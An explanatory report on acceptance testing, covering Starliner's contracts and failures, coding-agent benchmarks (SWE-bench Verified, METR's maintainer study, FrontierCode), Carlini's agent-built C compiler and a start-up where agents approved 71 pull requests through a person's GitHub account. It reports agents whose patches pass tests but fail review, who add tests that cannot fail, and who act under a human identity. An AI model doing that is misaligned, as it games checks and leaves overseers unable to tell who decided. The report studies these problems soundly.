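| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones by mid-2016 | 34 | 21 |
| Test flights listed as milestones | No, only the reviews before them | Yes |
| First uncrewed flight | December 2019, docking cancelled | March 2019, reached the station |
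| First flight with astronauts | June 2024, capsule returned empty | 2020 |

SpaceX also had failures. Its capsule returned safely from the station but exploded a month later in a ground test of its escape engines, and its parachutes failed in a drop test that same month. It had also put off upgrades to life support and propulsion until the crewed flight, so its uncrewed flight did not test the finished vehicle either. When the uncrewed flight took off, SpaceX had fully completed only 377 of the 617 verification notices (61 per cent) it needed for certification. The number of completed notices was evidently a poor guide to whether a flight would succeed.

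SpaceX's payment milestones included its two test flights, while Boeing's ended with the readiness reviews. Paying for completed flights is better than paying for reviews, but this difference probably doesn't explain the different results. SpaceX had flown cargo to the station for years in an earlier version of its capsule, while Starliner was new. Boeing also had a lot of money at stake in its flight, as the $410 million charge shows, and still did not run the full test. It would have been more useful to require a complete simulated mission, on the software version due to fly, before Boeing could pass the readiness review.

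The fixed price may have done more harm than the milestones. A company that must pay for its own extra tests has a reason to avoid them, and the NASA Office of Inspector General noted that Boeing and SpaceX might hesitate to commit to expensive testing unless NASA added money. NASA did add money for more parachute tests. But SpaceX worked under the same pressure, so a fixed price does not make a failure like Boeing's inevitable.

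NASA also loosened its own control over payments. The contracts barred it from paying for later missions until a company had passed a design certification review, but NASA waived that rule for one mission in 2018. A later audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had authorised further Boeing flights too early, and questioned $127.9 million in payments.

### The crewed flight of 2024

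Starliner carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. The main faults this time were in the hardware. The propulsion system leaked helium, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, so it could no longer move forward. The crew could dock only after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA brought the capsule back without the crew that September. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module also failed. Only one backup remained for that direction of control, and losing it would have killed anyone aboard, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

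In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, poor leadership and gaps in qualification, which means testing a component under the conditions it will meet in use. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that Starliner's thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed. The investigators traced this to weaknesses in Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making sure that parts function together. A thruster can pass its own tests and still overheat when it is installed among other hardware and fired as a mission requires.

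Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights. In 2019 the timer error had made them fire too much, which offered an easy explanation and may have delayed the search for a deeper cause. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the investigations of those flights had often stopped short of the direct cause or accepted a problem as unexplained. NASA and Boeing had closed all 80 recommendations by 2021, but the thrusters' heat problem remained, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown in early 2026.

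The investigators also named two root causes at NASA. Its hands-off approach early in the programme left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft to accept it, and its wish to have two successful suppliers led it to take greater risks. The first is a fair criticism of the contract, even though SpaceX succeeded under it. A buyer that keeps its distance may do well with a strong supplier, but it will learn late that another one is struggling. Schedule pressure probably made this worse. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date.

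Isaacman put part of the blame on NASA. "We accepted the vehicle," he said. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, he wants NASA to move from "insight" into its contractors' work to more hands-on "oversight" and to rebuild its own engineering staff.

### When many agents share one job

A large job split among coding agents has the same weakness, with many more places where parts meet. Suppose fifty agents build the city's payroll program. One writes the code that records shifts, and stores their length in minutes. Another writes the overtime calculation, which expects hours, and tests it on sample shifts it made up, also in hours. Both agents' tests pass, and a maintainer merges both pull requests. The sample shifts are the equivalent of Boeing's emulator, and they contain the same mistaken assumption as the code they test. Fifty merged pull requests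 therefore do not show that the program can pay anyone. Somebody has to run it from real timesheets to finished payslips, using all the agents' actual code, and check the results against pay that is known to be correct. The run also has to be repeated after the last change, which could be difficult if agents are merging code every few minutes. The team could freeze the code for the final run and make passing that run a hold point before launch.

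## Coding agents: patches that pass the tests and fail the maintainers

In Queensland and Canada, managers launched payroll systems that they knew had failed tests. Coding agents, by contrast, often produce work that passes every test but is still refused by the people responsible for the software. Researchers can measure how often this happens because AI companies grade their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked problems. A coding benchmark works much like a small acceptance test.

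SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a reported issue that a person later fixed. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch, or code change. A program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent cannot loosen these criteria or regrade its own failures, so in that respect the benchmark is stricter than the acceptance of Horizon was.

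### What maintainers did with patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would agree with the automatic marking. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, covering 95 of the 500 problems.

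The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and could accept a patch or ask for revisions. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The projects' usual automated checks would not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the agents.

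Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the models' patches passed the tests, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

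METR did not allow for uncertainty in the baseline, which rests on only 47 changes. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. It also varied between projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so it is hard to separate the project's standards from that person's.

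METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The mildest category, code quality, covered patches that were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, though many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on quality.

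These refusals have different causes. If a patch passes the tests but leaves the bug in place, better tests could have caught the problem. A patch that works but is badly written may have met every written criterion. It still makes work harder for whoever has to change the code next year, much as Phoenix's missing functions did for pay advisors.

METR did not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old by December 2026. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it looked only at models that were the best available when released,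 the difference shrank to 4 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The changes in the study were also small, with the human fixes averaging about 17 lines. A maintainer can read a patch of that size in full and review it without understanding how 100,000 lines fit together, so the conditions were fairly favourable for human review to catch what automated tests miss.

### Tests that refuse correct work

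Automated tests also reject some valid patches. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI found far more cases because it looked for them, auditing 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems, or about 82, had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

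The two results are compatible. OpenAI examined the problems that models kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 problems it found flawed are about 16 per cent of the full benchmark. METR's sample was small and not random. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

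Many of the faulty tests required details that the agent had no way of knowing. In one problem, the agent had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests tried to load a function of that name, which did not appear in the issue. An agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed before the tests checked whether its code worked.

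Other tests checked work that the task description hadn't requested. A change to a mathematics library had fixed three separate issues, and its tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. In Queensland, IBM repeatedly claimed that a "defect" was really a new requirement, and a supplier would have been right to claim that here.

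A model can also pass an underspecified test because it has memorized the answer. The answers to these problems are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of them from memory. In one case the tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the project's release notes. A developer without that knowledge could have done good work and still failed. A buyer faces the same problem when a supplier has seen the acceptance test beforehand, because passing it is then weak evidence of how well the supplier will do the next job.

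OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In 9.4 per cent of all tasks, weak tests were the fault that human reviewers chose most often. By the time OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

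A test suite's overall score can be correct even when the suite misjudges individual patches. If it wrongly rejects ten patches and wrongly passes ten others, the errors cancel out in the score, but the buyer has still added ten bad changes to the product and discarded ten good ones.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

One response is to write down what maintainers look for and grade patches against it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues created it at the company that makes Devin, a coding agent, and cite METR's experiments as one reason. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

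Each task has a list of criteria, and the task's author marks each one as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, such as a wrong result, a broken feature or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover things like style and readability. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise receives a weighted share of the available marks.

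Suppose an agent submits two patches. One clears every blocker and earns 80 per cent of the marks. The other would have earned 95 per cent but fails one blocker, so it scores zero. The agent averages 40 per cent, although half of its patches were good enough to merge. Since no patch can score more than 100 per cent, the average cannot exceed the share of patches that clear every blocker. A score of 49 per cent therefore means that at least 49 per cent of attempts were mergeable by the benchmark's criteria.

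Blockers resemble the major defects in Queensland's test plan, except that maintainers set the grades before seeing the agent's work. Some of the grades are debatable. One task requires a new function that prints every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see identical text, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A buyer who cares only about how the program behaves today might well accept the patch.

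The graders use several methods to avoid the mistakes in the older benchmarks. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model can adapt them when an agent has chosen a different function name. This would have rescued many of the patches that lacked `get_annotation`. Another model judges code quality, which raises the separate problem of whether to trust a model as an inspector. Before a task goes into use, its author also tests the grading by writing a lazy or wrong solution to see whether it passes, and a correct but unusual one to see whether it fails. Few of the acceptance tests in the procurement cases seem to have been checked this way.

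The second version came out on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it draws on 55 per cent more projects and has 43 per cent more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that a competent developer would infer. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

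Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5 per cent, down from 54.6 per cent on the previous version. Weaker models fell much further. Kimi K3, for example, dropped from 44.2 to 17.7 per cent, and its gap with Opus 5.5 grew from about 10 points to about 28. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

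These scores aren't directly comparable with METR's, because the tasks are larger and the criteria stricter, but they show that models newer than those METR tested still have the problem. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. It kept the tasks in the first version of its benchmark private to prevent models from learning the answers, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

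Human contributors would probably not score 100 per cent either, because maintainers evidently accept some work that they would refuse on closer inspection. In 80 per cent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews frequently found edge cases that the merged code had missed. In one task, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged version.

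### What a merge leaves unchecked

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful, across 582 public projects. Maintainers had merged 57 per cent of the changes they had decided on. Speed is convenient to study because an outsider can run the old and new versions and compare them.

The researchers did this for 30 merged changes. They ran each version 12 times at three sizes of workload. They counted a change as a success if it made the software at least 5 per cent faster, by a statistically clear margin, and reached any figure the agent had claimed. Eighteen changes succeeded. Three were faster but fell short of the agent's claim, six made no real difference and three made the software slower.

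All 30 changes came with new or altered tests, but those tests rarely checked the improvement. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed.

A change to rsbuild, a tool for building websites, shows why such a test is no evidence that a fix works. The agent had rewritten a function that handles file paths and added a test requiring it to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. Qi and colleagues timed the old function at about 41 microseconds, more than 2,000 times faster than the limit, so the test would pass even if the agent had made the function a thousand times slower.

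A test result is evidence for a claim only if that result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Here the test is certain to pass whether or not the fix works, so a maintainer who thought the fix had a 60 per cent chance of working before seeing the result should still think 60 per cent afterwards.

The same mistake is easy to make with the city's payroll. Suppose an agent says it has corrected the overtime rule and adds a test with an employee who works five eight-hour days. The old program already pays that employee correctly, so the test passes on both versions. A useful test would use the gardener who works four ten-hour days. It would fail on the old program, which underpays him, and pass on the new one.

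Some tests should pass on both the old and new code, because they check that a change hasn't broken anything else. A change that only makes a program faster shouldn't alter its results, and 21 of the 30 changes had no test that set a speed requirement. The figure of 17 in 28 is therefore not a count of bad tests. It is more worrying that only two of the 30 changes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance-related reason.

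The tests also missed side effects. By generating extra tests for every altered line, the researchers found that 14 of the 30 changes had side effects that were missing from their descriptions. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different answer on inputs the function was meant to handle. One agent changed how a Java library looks up entries in a compact table. With the four entries in the agent's test, the new method was 9 per cent slower. With 600 entries it was almost five times faster, but it could miss an entry if someone had added the entries in descending order. The tests that came with this change failed on the merged code, and the project later had to fix the fault.

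The failure rate may be lower across agents' work in general. The researchers chose changes that they could build and run in isolation, which favoured small ones whose gains easily disappear. The data also end in October 2025, so they miss the past year's models. But the results raise a problem for METR's approach, which treats the maintainer's decision as the correct answer. METR paid its maintainers and offered a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, but everyday merging can be much quicker. The owner of an audio library merged one agent's change four minutes after opening it, with no review or comment. The change was supposed to store a result so the program wouldn't have to recompute it, but the code never stored anything.

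Acceptance depended largely on a project's record of merging pull requests from agents. Maintainers accepted about a third of these changes in projects that had merged few earlier ones, and 84 per cent in projects that had merged nearly all of them. Qi and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the kind of test that came with a change. This may be partly sensible, since a good record is also evidence and maintainers with a long queue cannot measure everything. But it means that a merge often reflects confidence in agents more than inspection of the code.

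FrontierCode's graders run the agent's new tests on the unfixed code and require them to fail. Any team could automate this check for tests that are meant to demonstrate a fix. It would help, but it isn't sufficient, because a test can fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that exists only in the new version, so somebody still has to look at why it failed. For claims about speed, the test also needs a realistic amount of data.

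### A compiler with a 99 per cent pass rate

Individual patches are a poor guide to what happens when agents build an entire product. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes such an attempt. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run, so a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong results.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on a compiler for the C language. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file that marked it as taken, wrote the code, merged it with the other agents' code and then took another task. No manager, human or AI, assigned the work. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99 per cent of most of the standard test suites he tried, and it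 could build Linux, the operating system that runs most servers.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. He wrote that the program checking the agents' work had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise they would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from merging code that broke existing features.

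Test suites made the work easy to divide, because each agent could take a different failing test. Linux was harder to divide, because all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then built most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only some of its files with the new compiler, so that each agent could search for faults in different files. Even then, some pairs of files failed when combined, although each file worked separately, the kind of fault that Boeing's segmented tests missed on Starliner.

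He had asked for an optimising compiler, meaning one that makes programs run fast, with no dependencies on other software. It also had to be compatible with GCC and able to build Linux. His own account makes it possible to compare these requirements with the result:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Build Linux | Met on three types of processor, though on x86, the usual type in PCs, it needs GCC for one start-up stage |
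| Support several types of processor | Met |
| Produce fast programs | Not met: they run less efficiently than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations turned off |
| Depend on no other software | Not fully met: its own assembler and linker, which finish the translation, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's |
| Be compatible with GCC | Partly met: it builds many large projects but cannot yet replace GCC |

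The 99 per cent pass rate does not reflect any of these shortfalls, because the test suites mostly check whether a compiled program gives the right answer, and a slow program can still do so.

Outside users soon found others. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) dates Carlini's post to 5 February. A day later a GitHub user, figitaki (2026), proposed a fix for the first issue on the project's list. On some recent versions of Linux, the compiler could not build "hello world", a beginner's program that prints a single greeting. The compiler used some standard files from GCC but looked for them only in the folders for GCC versions 10 to 14, and newer systems came with version 15. The proposed fix added the folders for versions 15 and 16, so the same failure could return with version 17.

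The compiler failed because files were not where it expected them, not because it mistranslated C. The agents had presumably worked and run every test on machines with an older GCC, where the files were in the expected place. A trial on a handful of users' own computers would probably have caught the problem within minutes. User acceptance testing is meant to catch such problems, and the agents' many tests were not a substitute for it.

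Other outsiders tested whether the new compiler translates programs correctly. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, discusses results from Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random programs for testing compilers. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, about 9 per cent overall. A mistranslation is worse than a refusal to compile because the user gets a program that runs but gives wrong results. Regehr considers the compiler better than a student's course project but far worse than production compilers such as GCC.

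The compiler could pass 99 per cent of the standard tests and still have a 9 per cent error rate on random programs that the agents had not seen. The agents could run the standard suites as often as they liked and fix whatever failed, so by the end the pass rate mostly reflected how thoroughly they had done this. The random programs are deliberately strange, so ordinary code would probably fail less often, and the compiler did build several large, real programs correctly enough to run. Even if no agent cheats, a pass rate on tests that the agents have used for practice is likely to be too high, so buyers benefit from keeping some tests back from the supplier.

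In a review that Modular published, Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, still praised the result as a "competent textbook implementation" and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Carlini wanted to find the limits of the model, not to sell a compiler, and he disclosed the compiler's main weaknesses. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which might well do better. But Carlini's warning that with autonomous work "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done" applies to them too.

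### More code without many more users

A change can pass its tests, satisfy the maintainer and work as described, and still be of little use to anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

At the top of that range, developers would be doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release. Some of the extra work may be making releases larger or better, which a count of releases doesn't measure. Some of it may be waiting for review and testing, or may never have been worth releasing. The figures alone don't show how much each of these explains.

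Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. People need only so much new software, and a program can improve a great deal without attracting new users. Many of the most valuable repairs, such as closing a security hole, would not change downloads. Still, if agents were mostly building things that people wanted and could not get before, we would expect some increase in use.

Downloads would not measure how well the city's payroll system works, because employees cannot choose another one. The city would do better to count how many people receive the right pay each fortnight and how many have to ask for a correction.

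## A fintech start-up's merge gate: approvals that cannot be traced to a person

At Bashi AI, a London start-up, nobody can establish who approved more than a quarter of the changes merged in one two-week period. That at least seemed clear in the case of the audio library, whose owner merged an agent's useless change within four minutes. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He is the company's technical lead, so he was studying his own team and, to a large extent, himself.

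Bashi AI is building a program that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for lending funds, whose analysts make the decision. Manji works with two software engineers. He ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. Some wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests, and another did the merging. The agents had no accounts of their own on GitHub, the service that hosts the code, so they used people's accounts, mostly his.

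He associates 657 of the pull requests, about 84 per cent, with agents. Only 229 of these carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from his account, though they had no marker. He could check the transcripts of agent sessions for 342 of the 428, and agents had opened 330 of those. The real share may be higher, since the engineers also used agents and did not always mark the results.

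### What the gate was meant to prove

Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected their confidential documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accounting firm reports on a company's controls using the criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). One criterion requires the company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software.

The criterion does not require review by a second person, as both Manji and Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* point out. But according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the guidance accompanying the criteria calls for separation of duties, meaning that nobody may approve or test their own work. In the city's payroll office, for example, the clerk who enters a bonus should not also approve it, so that someone else has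 a chance to catch a mistake or fraud.

Bashi AI used a merge gate to show this. GitHub would block a change from entering the main branch, the shared copy of the code, unless an account other than the author's had approved it and the required automated tests had passed. An auditor can look up both facts for any change. The auditor would ordinarily take the approval as evidence that a second person had examined the work, which assumes that only one person acts through each account.

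### 71 approvals through one account

The gate stayed on from 3 October, and by the end of the study 263 changes had passed through it into the main branch, not counting routine updates by a bot. All had a valid approval. For 192 of them, it came from an engineer's account. For the other 71, or 27 per cent, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of those cases the change also carried an agent's marker, so an agent had worked on both the change and its approval, although the record shows one colleague checking another.

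Manji had set up sessions to read engineers' pull requests, confirm that the tests had passed on the current version, and approve them in his name. Sometimes a session relayed a decision he had already made, and sometimes he left the decision to a session with instructions to review critically. He kept no record of which approvals were which, so nobody, including Manji, can now tell whether a person considered any particular one of these 71 changes.

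| Step | What the records show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | Agent markers, and the command that opened the pull request | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | The session's own review, in its transcript | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account and the session | Nothing important |
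| Merging | The account, and usually the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

Separation of duties depends on two people's judgement, which a second person's name on the form does not supply. Manji may still be responsible for whatever happens under his name, as a manager is for an assistant who uses the manager's signature stamp. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where Manji expects an auditor to look.

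The count seems reliable. Manji matched GitHub's records to the session transcripts, then checked 15 of the matched approvals by hand and found all 15 correct. He had an interest in making his company look well run, and he wrote the paper with Claude's help, but this result is awkward for a firm about to face an audit. The transcripts came only from his own computer, so he could not tell whether agents had also submitted some of the engineers' approvals, and the true number of agent-submitted approvals may be higher than 71. Two weeks at a firm with three engineers can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because client confidentiality prevents him from releasing the transcripts.

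### Recomputing the gate from the records

GitHub enforces a gate at the moment of the merge, and only on the branches that the gate covers. Manji also wrote a check that works afterwards, from the records of what happened. For each merged pull request, it does the following:

1. It identifies the exact version of the change that went in.
2. It looks for an approval of that version, from an account other than the author's, dated before the merge. It ignores approvals that the reviewer later replaced or that GitHub cancelled.
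3. It finds the latest run of the required tests on that version that began before the merge. That run must also have finished before the merge, and passed.

Suppose an engineer approves a correction to the city's overtime rule at 10:00, and the tests pass at 10:05. At 10:10 the agent changes how the program rounds hours. Someone merges the new version at 10:12, and its tests pass at 10:20. The pull request will later show an approval and a passing test, but neither counts, because the engineer approved an older version and the tests finished eight minutes after the merge.

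| Period | Merged into | Merges | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 27 September | All branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | All branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October | Main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| From 3 October | Other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Most of the failures predate the rule. Administrators could merge without approval until late September. The 24 later failures happened because someone or something had temporarily switched off enforcement, a merging tool had misread the test results, or the change had gone into a working branch that the gate did not cover. Manji counts 17 of the 24 as violations, all but one of them during a recorded security emergency. The other seven were merges into working branches, which the company had never promised to protect.

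A merge gate keeps no list of the merges it failed to stop. While enforcement is off, merges go through, and anyone who later looks at the gate's current settings will see only that it is on. The dates and versions are kept whether or not enforcement is on, so a check that reads them can find the exceptions. The check also looks up the individual test run instead of relying on another tool's summary. Checking all 786 pull requests took about a thousand automated queries, few enough for a company to repeat the check regularly.

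The check relies on the records GitHub has kept, and it doesn't show what the required tests covered, although that coverage changed during the study. It also passed all 71 changes that agents had approved through Manji's account, because it can verify that the gate followed its rule but not that the rule ensured a second person made a decision.

### When review made a difference

Manji asked the two engineers privately how they reviewed agents' work. Neither claimed to have read and understood every changed line; on a five-point scale, one chose 3 and the other 4. The engineer who chose 3 used review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. Agents therefore helped review some of the 192 changes approved by the engineers' accounts, though all 192 have at least a stated human decision behind them.

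Both engineers said review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The other tried boundary values, the inputs at the edge of what a program should accept. Reading the change alone or confirming what the automated tests already showed added little. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only two people and both report to the author, but it fits the payroll example, in which a reviewer who compares the code only with the specification will never find the wrong overtime rule.

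From 28 September, GitHub cancelled approvals on a quarter of the pull requests because a later commit had changed the version, sometimes only to bring in other people's work from the main branch. Reviewers then had to approve again, which one engineer said took "close to zero effort" when the work itself was unchanged. Tying each approval to an exact version helps prevent later changes from being merged without review, but it also trains reviewers to approve work they have no reason to reread.

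The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. By contrast, the Post Office's conditional acceptance of Horizon produced a signed list of repairs. Manji advises reviewers who want a fix to request changes, which withholds approval until the author has made them.

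### Counting people by their accounts

Researchers who study public projects have a similar difficulty. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests and concluded that people still control almost all merges. Even for the tools whose agents opened at least 96 per cent of the pull requests, automation merged fewer than 0.1 per cent. But they classified an account as an agent's if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot", so every merge that an agent made through Manji's account would have counted as human. They acknowledge part of the problem, noting that when automation merges a change, the log records what carried out the merge but not who decided on it.

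Two projects show how large the error can be. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical proof whose code came entirely from language models, but the project's history credits 83 per cent of its 2,778 commits, or saved changes, to human accounts. At the software company Honeycomb, 55 of 96 changes written by an autonomous agent lacked the usual co-author line, so a count based on that line would have missed 57 per cent of them. Because the agent had its own account, Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* could still give an exact count.

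The tools also lack a way to record the decision behind an approval. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with their suppliers' terms of service. The terms make users responsible for checking the agents' output, but the researchers found no record in any of the workflows that would show a user had done so. An approval records that someone with authority acted, but not what that person understood. Other readers refuted five of the eight claims Farrag and Saber first made that something was missing, but Manji's inability to reconstruct his own decisions independently supports this one.

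### Hasty approvals by people

If people barely look at what they approve, it may not matter much whether an agent approves it instead. There is some evidence that people barely look. Vercel, which runs a web hosting platform, found that people had approved over half of the pull requests in one large codebase without comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work. Between the earliest and latest tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The agents may have improved over that time, which would justify some of the change.

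Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in public projects had no review. That figure looks worse than it is, because most of those pull requests were in projects where the researchers had none by people to compare them with. In projects with both kinds of author, their data show people taking part in the review of 30 per cent of agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of other people's. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with 2 per cent of those on people's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

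Even a careless human approval has some value as a record, because it identifies a person who can say what they checked. The Horizon inquiry could question people about acceptance forms they had signed more than twenty years earlier. If an agent approves a change in Manji's name, an investigator will question him about something he may never have seen.

### Separate identities and separate credentials

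Manji recommends recording who decided to accept a change separately from which account submitted the approval. Agents would have their own accounts, and only people would hold the credentials for approvals that count. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them, so the company would need a rule that counts approvals only from a list of named people. People have to submit their decisions through a channel that agents cannot use, because an agent's note that Manji agreed does not prove that he did. He also wants teams to state what an approval means, for instance that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but did not necessarily read every line.

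Other companies let agents approve changes openly. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes the system at Rewind, a backup company, where an AI reviewer approves low-risk changes under its own labelled account. If an agent wrote the change, a person must merge it. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19 per cent of pull requests are approved without a human reviewer. The company labels and logs each of these, and it consulted its auditors before expanding the practice. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count its AI reviewer's approvals towards the number a project requires.

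These are the companies' own accounts, and whether a model's review is good enough to replace a person's is a separate question. But they show that a company can use agents as reviewers without recording their approvals as a person's. Rewind's safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the person who presses the button may also have asked the agent for the change, leaving only one person involved. GitHub is stricter with its own coding agent and doesn't count an approval from whoever requested the work.

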